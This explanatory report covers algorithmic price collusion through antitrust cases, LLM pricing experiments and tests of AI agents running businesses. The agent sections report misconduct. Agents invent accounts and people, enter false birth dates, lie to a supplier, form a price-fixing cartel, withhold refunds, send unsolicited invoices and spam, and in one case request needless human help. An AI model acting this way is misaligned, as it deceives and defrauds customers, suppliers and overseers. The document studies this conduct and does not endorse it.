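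This doesn't rule out collusion, because a cartel also cuts its prices when demand falls. The two coat shops in the previous section charged £11 above cost when they competed and £16.50 when they colluded perfectly. If weaker demand lowers the 33 in their demand formula to 24, the competing shops cut their margin to £8 and the colluding shops to £12. The colluding shops make the larger cut but still charge more.

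Calder-Wang and Kim therefore used a test designed to separate the two explanations. They first estimated how renters choose between buildings. They then used these estimates to calculate the markup each landlord would charge if it maximized only its own profit, and if users of the same software maximized their profits together. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's cost. Under the correct theory, the estimated cost should not change with conditions that affect only competition, such as which other buildings are nearby.

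The test favoured joint profit maximization. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment, which is less than 2 percent of a $1,500 rent. The White House Council of Economic Advisers adapted their approach to more recent data and estimated an average of $70 a month for 2023.

The first finding, about booms and downturns, is more certain than either dollar figure. The test compares only two theories, and if the model of renters' choices is wrong, the markups will be wrong too. The data also end before RealPage's newest product, AI Revenue Management, was widely used.

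Even if the lower estimate of $25 a month is right, the renters' settlement looks small. Before lawyers' fees, $360 million would refund that overcharge on about 170,000 apartments for the seven years the settlement covers. Greystar alone manages almost five times as many apartments, though the software did not price all of them. The plaintiffs could have claimed three times their losses at trial, so they probably settled for much less to avoid the risk of losing.

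### Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests accused casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, including Caesars and Wynn, of inflating room rates with software licensed from Cendyn. The guests alleged that the hotels accepted about 90 percent of the software's recommendations.

A judge in Nevada dismissed the case. The hotels had started using the software at different times over about ten years, which made a common plan less likely, and they did not have to accept its prices. The guests also did not claim that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another. Each hotel apparently put its own data into its own copy of the software.

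On appeal, the guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim and argued instead that the licences together restrained trade, even without an agreement among the hotels. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025, because the licences did not restrict how any hotel set its prices. Buying a product that helps a firm compete is ordinary business, even if several competitors buy the same one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

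The Ninth Circuit did not rely on the software's effect on prices, so its reasoning would apply even if the hotels' rates were too high, as the guests claimed. RealPage was in a weaker position because it pooled private data, used guardrails and hosted meetings. But the Justice Department's claim that landlords aligned their rents through separate contracts with RealPage resembles the argument that failed in *Gibson*. Because RealPage settled, no court will decide that claim against it.

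### Airlines and ATPCO, 1992 and 2026

The airline industry had a case of this kind before online shopping existed. Airlines own the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which collects their fares and distributes them to competitors and booking systems. In the 1980s and early 1990s, an airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the earliest day anyone could buy a ticket at that fare.

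An airline that wanted to raise a $200 fare to $240 would lose passengers if it did so immediately and its competitor stayed at $200. So it filed the $240 fare with a first ticket date two weeks away and lost no sales while it waited for the competitor to respond. If the competitor filed the same increase for the same date, both went ahead. Otherwise, the first airline withdrew its fare. Airlines could also mark fares on different routes with the same code to signal to a competitor that a price cut on one route was a response to the competitor's cut on another.

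The Justice Department sued ATPCO and eight airlines in December 1992, alleging that they had used this system to negotiate. The department estimated that passengers had overpaid by up to almost $2 billion. Two airlines settled immediately and the other six in 1994. The settlements restricted advance announcements and the codes that linked fares, but let airlines keep publishing their current fares through ATPCO.

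In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Amalia Miller (2010) found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may therefore have switched to other ways of coordinating. That is a reason to be cautious about the RealPage settlement, which also bans particular methods.

ATPCO was sued again on 4 November 2026, when ticket buyers filed *Ward v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* in federal court in Seattle. The other defendants are its subsidiary 3Victors and seven airlines or their parent companies, including American, Delta, United and Southwest. ch-aviation's *US airlines face two fare-fixing class actions* reports a second proposed class action.

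Hagens Berman, the plaintiffs' law firm, says in *Airline Pricing Information-Exchange* (2026) that 3Victors collects data from participating airlines on what customers search for, then sells its analysis back to them. The firm says that airlines that sit on ATPCO's board or use its competitive pricing tools carry about 80 percent of domestic passengers. It also alleges that pricing staff from competing airlines meet at ATPCO's working groups and conferences. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes the shared material as proprietary information about dynamic pricing.

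These allegations resemble those in RealPage more than those in the 1992 case. The 1992 case concerned announcements that every airline could see, whereas the new one concerns private data that a company owned by the airlines allegedly collects and resells. Much will depend on what the data contain, since a report on total searches for flights from Seattle to Denver would be far less useful for coordination than one showing what a competitor offered each customer. In MyNorthwest's *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs said that passengers may be paying 10 to 20 percent too much, but that is one side's estimate at the start of a case.

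### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition does not exempt public data. A firm breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price.

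The law also makes lawsuits easier to start. In federal court, plaintiffs who can show only that competitors charged similar prices usually lose before they see any internal documents. Under AB 325, a complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can examine emails and software logs, and some defendants with good cases will settle to avoid the expense of this process. To win at trial, plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement or coercion, so hotels in the same position as those in Las Vegas would have a good defence.

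New York's law is narrower but stricter. Since December 2025, it has banned rental software that collects prices or lease information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations also breaks the law, even without proof of an agreement with a competitor. In November 2025, RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech and applies even to advice that uses only public data.

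Neither law covers two firms whose separately developed programs learn to keep prices high. AB 325 applies only to common algorithms, and New York's law only to software that gathers information from several landlords.

### Proposed reforms

Some proposals would ban particular software designs. A ban on using competitors' private data is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check what goes into a program without understanding everything it does. It mainly hurts small landlords, who have too few leases to produce a good forecast alone. The RealPage settlement therefore lets a landlord whose building has less than two years of data use data from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area and the landlord has no comparable data.

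A ban on private data would not affect software that reacts to public prices. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Joseph Harrington (2018) proposed banning pricing algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing competitors. A court can't directly examine a manager's thinking for such a strategy, but it could test a program by feeding it a competitor's price cut and recording the response. However, firms also match price cuts in ordinary competition, and the simulations described earlier show how easily a test can confuse this with punishment. A program that keeps learning may also behave differently a month after it passes the test.

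Audits would examine what a seller did instead of how its software works. The audit described in the previous section checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices, but the auditor has to know the seller's costs. Suppose the two coat shops collude perfectly at £16.50 above cost. If a shop convinces the auditor that each coat costs £8.25 more than it does, that price looks like its most profitable response to its competitor. A regulator would need reliable cost records for every product it checked, which is realistic for petrol but much harder for an online shop with a million items.

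The most ambitious proposal is to hold firms liable for the outcome, whether or not they agreed on anything. The lawyer Donald Turner argued against such liability in 1962. He reasoned that a seller with few competitors can't avoid considering how they will respond, so a court would be ordering it to behave irrationally. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a seller can choose not to cooperate in keeping prices high, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to cut prices.

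Software strengthens Posner's case somewhat, because a firm can change a program's objective and then check the program's logs. But courts would still have to estimate the competitive price, and prices can be high because a product is scarce, because it is better than its competitors, or because one shop updates its prices faster than another. In that last case, neither shop would learn from a fine what to do differently.

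A more limited Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, was first introduced in 2024. It would let courts presume an agreement when competitors share private data through a pricing algorithm, and the firms would have to disprove it. This would help plaintiffs in cases like RealPage and perhaps the new airline suits, but it would not have helped the Las Vegas hotel guests, who never claimed that the software pooled the hotels' private data.

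## Language models as price setters

A firm can now automate its prices without specialized pricing software by describing the task to a general-purpose language model in a few sentences and asking for a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed the experiment that most later research copies. They note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

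### One round of pricing

In each round, the seller's software sends the model a text, called a prompt, with five parts:

1. A goal, such as maximizing long-run profit.
2. The cost of a unit and a ceiling on the price.
3. A table of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit.
4. The plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round.
5. A request to explain its reasoning, write new plans and insights, and name a price.

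The notes are there because a model handles each request separately and remembers nothing from the one before.

The market is the one Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, with a competitive price of 1.47, a monopoly price of 1.93 and, in this version, 100 potential customers. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.80, so each sells 40.8 units and earns 32.7. If one then cuts its price to 1.70, the other's table shows sales of 34.0 and a profit of 27.2. The model pricing for that second seller might write a plan to hold at 1.80 for one more round and then match the cut, and give 1.80 as its price. In the next round it reads that plan alongside the new figures.

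Calvano's Q-learning sellers started with no knowledge and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, and the experiment doesn't train it further. Everything it learns about this market is in the table and its own notes. An experiment lasts 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks for sellers who reprice every hour. So den Boer and colleagues' objection to Q-learning, that the profits from learned collusion arrive too late to matter, doesn't apply. But researchers can't look up what a language model would do in every situation, as they can with a Q-learning program.

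Fish and colleagues did not give the agents the demand formula or tell them that the rival was software. The agents could not communicate except through prices. (In a later experiment by the AI company Andon Labs, agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.)

### Small changes in the instructions

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. They used GPT-4, which had been the best of the available models at finding a monopolist's price. They compared two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting wording" instead mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".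 They ran each version 21 times, giving both sellers the same wording in each run.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit wording, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales, the agents consistently said yes, so the undercutting wording did not work by teaching them something new.

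When the two sellers had different versions, the one with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. Firms therefore face the same problem as the factory owners in the theory of strategic delegation. Each has a reason to choose the aggressive instructions, but both earn less if both do.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these price levels are mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the profit wording again with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the profit gain was only about 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the gain would have been almost 0.9, so in some runs the prices were probably far too high or far apart.

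Wording also affects how agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, where competition should push bids up to the item's full value. On average, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Price wars

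To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than starting one. Agents given the profit wording wrote about 60 percent of them.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins", and asked the model for a price again. Sentences against undercutting raised the price by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 trials. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so deleting the old notes cannot explain both results.

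This is good evidence that concern about price wars raises the agents' prices, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the overcharge, since 0.039 is about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues note that the sentences had less effect on agents with the profit wording, perhaps because those agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about them.

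The evidence that agents punish price cuts is much weaker. With the profit wording, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower when the rival's last price was 0.10 lower. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment, and found a steeper response with this wording than with the undercutting wording. But in this market, a seller maximizing only its current-round profit would respond more strongly. Its best price is 1.47 against a rival at 1.47 and about 1.66 against a rival at 1.93, a change of roughly 0.04 for every 0.10 change in the rival's price. The agents seem to keep prices high mostly by avoiding cuts, and a rival that did cut would have faced little punishment.

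### Sellers that differ in patience, data or software

Real competitors rarely have identical software and identical goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to test which differences affect collusion. They varied the agents' patience by telling each one how far ahead to maximize profit, and their data by limiting access to competitors' past prices.

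The theory of tacit collusion predicts that both differences will lower prices. A seller whose discount factor is below the threshold, which is 1/2 in the simplest case, will undercut, and a more patient rival then gains nothing by holding back. Poor data raises the threshold. If a seller recognizes a rival's price cut only with probability $\rho$, and otherwise mistakes it for weak demand, the condition becomes

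$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5, the rival needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to resist undercutting.

The experiments agreed with these predictions:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning, still learning | 8% |
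| Language model against Q-learning, no longer learning | 2% |
| Larger model against smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

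The rise from 22 to 36 percent with a third seller looks odd, since more sellers should make collusion harder. Part of the explanation may be that collusion can raise prices further when there are more sellers. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, perfect collusion would raise prices by 31 percent with two sellers, 46 percent with three and 54 percent with four. If the market in this experiment behaves similarly, two and three agents achieved similar shares of the possible increase, and four achieved a far smaller share.

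### Who raises the price and who profits

Lee mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, each in the cheapest version its provider offered in September 2026 and with as little reasoning as the provider allowed. The instructions were a shortened form of the profit wording. Each mixture had 20 runs of 200 rounds. These are some of the results:

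| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price because Gemini had the highest price both at the start and when it levelled off. The GPT sellers never settled on a price, and two of them were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

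Gemini raised the price, but its rivals collected more of the profit. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller an advantage worth about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In human industries, economists call this pattern price leadership: the leader keeps its price high and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less. An authority that pursued the firm whose software raised prices would therefore be targeting the user of the model that gained least among the three that colluded.

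The leader could have matched the lower price. After round 30, though, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18 percent of the time. High prices that survive without retaliation are closer to a failure to learn than to collusion in Calvano's sense. The clearest examples are the four runs in which all the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.60 would have earned about 14 times as much in that round.

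With 20 runs each, the estimates for individual mixtures are uncertain. On Lee's main test, no mixed market differs significantly from its single-model counterparts after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Two sellers that share one model

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study a theoretical market in which two sellers rely on the same model and its provider retrains it from time to time. The model has some bias towards high prices, and its "output fidelity" is how closely its recommendations follow that bias. Firms have good reason to want high fidelity, since a system that gives consistent answers is easier to test.

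Cao and Hu find that prices always end up competitive when fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, both competitive and high prices can last, and the model's initial bias determines which the market reaches. If fidelity is perfect, full collusion follows from almost any starting point.

An example simpler than theirs shows why there is a threshold. Take the two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, and the profits from the earlier Q-learning example. Suppose the shared model gives both sellers the same price with probability $f$ and otherwise picks a price at random for each. The average profits from the two recommendations are then

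$$\text{1.93 earns } 0.3375f+0.2278(1-f),\qquad \text{1.47 earns } 0.2229f+0.2954(1-f).$$

The high price earns more when $f$ is above about 0.37. If retraining favours whichever price earned more, the model will recommend the high price more often above that point and less often below it. Neither seller has to know that the other uses the same model.

In Cao and Hu's model, high prices are more durable when the provider retrains less often, because each update averages over more results and a run of bad luck is less likely to return the market to competition. The argument depends on the provider retraining the model on how well its pricing advice performed. A general-purpose provider may not do this, though a specialized pricing vendor has more reason to.

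### What the agent sees

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market that should be much harder on sellers. The goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so most of the conventional learning programs they tested ended up charging close to cost.

The experiments used the language model in two ways. In the first, as in the work of Fish and colleagues, it set a price every round after receiving the full history, including the rival's prices. In the second, it received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, returned a probability for each of 21 prices. Ordinary software then drew prices using those probabilities. The second method is cheaper because it needs far fewer requests to the model. When two copies of the same agent competed, prices stayed high with the first method and fell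 close to cost with the second.

Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated goods. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history lowered prices most. Each variation had only five runs, and results varied widely from run to run, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any effect. The ranking agrees with what Keppo and colleagues found when they restricted one seller's data.

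A firm can also have a good reason to let a language model set its prices even if prices never rise. Over 2,000 rounds, the summary version earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit against each of four conventional learning programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting.

A competitor can exploit the version that holds prices up. One conventional program used the language model's price to calculate what every price on its own list would have earned, and it priced just below the language model's high price. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped pricing high and both prices fell. Over 300 rounds, the conventional program took 71 percent of the profit.

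### Why the studies disagree

The most direct comparison is Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market, wording and number of rounds. The profit wording again produced higher prices than the undercutting wording, but the high prices only partly carried over. With the undercutting wording, GPT-4 had charged 1.69 on average, above the competitive price of 1.47, while DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged below it.

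Differences between models also explain much of the apparent conflict between studies over how the number of sellers affects prices. With four sellers, Keppo and colleagues found prices only 11 percent above the competitive level, while Lee found prices about 44 percent above it with Claude and about 13 percent above it with DeepSeek. Keppo and colleagues had also used a DeepSeek model, though a different one. For a given model, more sellers probably make high prices harder to sustain, but four sellers can still keep prices high if their models stop cutting them early.

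The findings on patience conflict more directly. When Fish and colleagues added "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later" to the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. Short-sighted agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, however, charged competitive prices. The difference is probably due to the instructions. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a definite horizon, while Fish and colleagues didn't specify how much later profit was worth and still asked for profits "over many periods" in the same prompt.

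The length of an experiment can also affect its result. If Bichler and colleagues had stopped their last test after 150 rounds, they would have recorded a high price that was about to collapse. Lee checked for this in markets where all four sellers used the same model and found almost identical results after 200 and 300 rounds. Prices that look stable among copies of the same model may still fall when a rival keeps looking for a profitable price cut.

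### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra also tested three remedies, with seven runs for each. Without any remedy, agents given the profit wording charged 1.73 on average. Warning the agents in the prompt that an authority was monitoring the market lowered the average to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

Under the next remedy, the simulated regulator subtracted a penalty from each seller's profit in every round. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned less. The average price fell to 1.51, and three of the seven runs ended above the competitive level.

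For the third remedy, Garra added a seller that charged random prices around 1.47. This lowered the competitive price for the other two sellers to about 1.38, and they charged even less, 1.33 on average. An authority can't easily create a competitor, though, and prices below the competitive level may drive real firms out of the market.

Penalties seem the most practical of the three, but Garra's regulator could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula. A real regulator would have to estimate it and would face the same difficulties as courts. Seven runs are also too few to establish how much better penalties work than a warning.

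Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee describes work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who tested models from three companies in markets where sellers choose quantities. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A firm that relies on such an instruction should therefore test it on the model it uses, and test again when the provider updates the model. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that an agent's stated reasoning is not a sufficient check on its pricing.

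Most experiments of this kind apply a remedy while prices are still forming. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) instead starts from saved histories in which agents already collude, and studies whether the collusion lasts after the researchers remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. This is closer to the problem a competition authority would face, because it usually starts investigating after prices have risen.

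## AI agents that run whole businesses

The language models in the pricing experiments set one price per round and could communicate only through those prices. A model that runs a whole business also decides what to sell, bargains with suppliers and answers complaints, and it can email its competitors.

Such an agent starts with some money and a goal, usually profit, and then works in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, such as to send an email or change a price, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and outputs the next instruction. People do the physical work. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and months of business records do not fit. The agent therefore writes notes to read later, and the software replaces older records with summaries. Some agents can also start sub-agents,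 which are copies of a model that handle separate tasks.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It emailed Andon Labs to have the shop restocked, and Andon Labs employees also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

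The shop lost money, largely because the agent was too generous. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. During a craze for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and a large order caused its steepest loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

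Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. In this shop, nearly all the requests came from customers, who want lower prices than owners do.

For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

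### An AI chief executive and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent, Claudius, a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it.

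Cash was meant to stop the agents from giving discounts, and after it arrived the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. For example, if the shop had gone from 100 discounts of 50 cents and 10 refunds of $3 a month to 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the monthly cost would have risen from $80 to $100.

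Anthropic found a checklist more useful than Cash, the AI manager. The checklist required Claudius to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Prices went up and delivery estimates got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Cash added pressure but little information, and because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the two shared many blind spots. An AI manager, like a human reviewer, seems to help only when it has information the system lacks.

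Weeks with losses became rare in the second phase. No one can tell how much the checklist contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months. Customer behavior also changed, as Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

The agents also continued to overlook legal limits. An engineer proposed locking in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, with one side later paying the other the difference from the market price. Cash called the idea brilliant and began arranging it, until another employee explained that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When a customer reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

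### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies by the summer of 2025. Its agents made all the business decisions and could pay the company to handle ordering and restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs also set up the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and the Stockholm café mentioned earlier, where agents manage human employees.

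The results so far are mixed. A Gemini model lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. That loss is hard to judge without the café's rent and sales, since many new cafés lose money under human managers. If the café has done better since, the reason may be that its start-up costs were already paid when the GPT model took over.

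Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* collects press coverage of both businesses. According to one headline about the San Francisco shop, the AI lied, watched its workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A review of the café mentions mixed-up orders and ethical problems. Mistakes like these are more serious than mispricing a tungsten cube because they affect people who depend on the business for their wages.

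Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the agent in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it "started to become a bit boring". After a year, he said, he doubted humans could do much better.

### Fifteen real businesses

Anthropic's employees were friendly customers who worked near the fridge. It is harder for an agent to think of a business and find strangers who will pay. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose name recalls the test Mustafa Suleyman proposed, gave three models this task with real money.

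*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, online payments, web hosting, email, a browser and the ability to start sub-agents. The agents were not allowed to contact potential customers uninvited. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

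| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $95, $503 | $18, $254 | $130, $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra ranked first because it lost the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news summary, also reports Andon Labs' remark that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. The results still support Astra's calculation, since an agent that spent nothing would have made zero profit and finished ahead of every business in the test.

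Claude found customers, but it paid too much for them. Its Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy-code reports for builders, sold four reports at $79 each, spent about $113 per report, and lost $134. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two sales and lost $503, half of Claude's total loss.

All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4 percent. Claude's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales and about $1,650 in revenue at the human rate. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would still have lost a little money, even before the cost of filling 15 more orders.

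Three days is a short time to judge a new company. A builder who buys one energy report may buy more later, and the test counts the money spent on advertising to him but not his later orders. It also leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

The models' conduct differed as well. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the agents were meant to work without it.

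### Invoices for strangers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a test with far fewer rules. Seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payments company Stripe. They had 72 hours, and their main instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

Together the agents sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that one of them paid itself. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that checked people's public software code and sent them free reports in order to sell them a longer one. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it turned to Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and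 concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, offered to rewrite CVs. It took 373 addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work and emailed them repeatedly. One recipient complained publicly of about three messages a day. Grok also switched to sending invoices after reaching its email limit, though it billed only $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing and cancelled every invoice.

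The email limit failed because it restricted only one way of contacting people. Make Me a Million-Bench banned uninvited contact by any route, and the misconduct it reported was much milder. But Andon Labs also used newer models and gave them more money for advertising, so the ban may not explain the whole difference. A clean test would give the same models both sets of instructions.

Almost every agent in this test also spent most of its 72 hours idle, and one was idle for more than 40 hours straight. The seven agents spent a total of about $360 on their businesses, while running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. If each of the 15 agents in Andon Labs' test cost as much to run, model costs would add $6,000 to their reported losses of $2,742.

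### A simulated year with a vending machine

Testing agents in real businesses is slow and expensive, and no two businesses face the same customers, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that the best models of early 2025 usually made a profit, but that every model had some runs that failed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or start a string of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not tend to occur when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

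The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent that it "will be judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately.

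Agents in the Arena can therefore explicitly agree on prices, which the pricing agents could not do. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel there and recruited all three of its competitors, according to Claude World. In its solo runs, it falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" and got a 40 percent discount. It also listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies for the year.

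### Better conduct and lower earnings

The next releases showed no steady trend. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that its publisher, Andon Labs, had reported in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing schemes, though less often, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent under one of them. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7.

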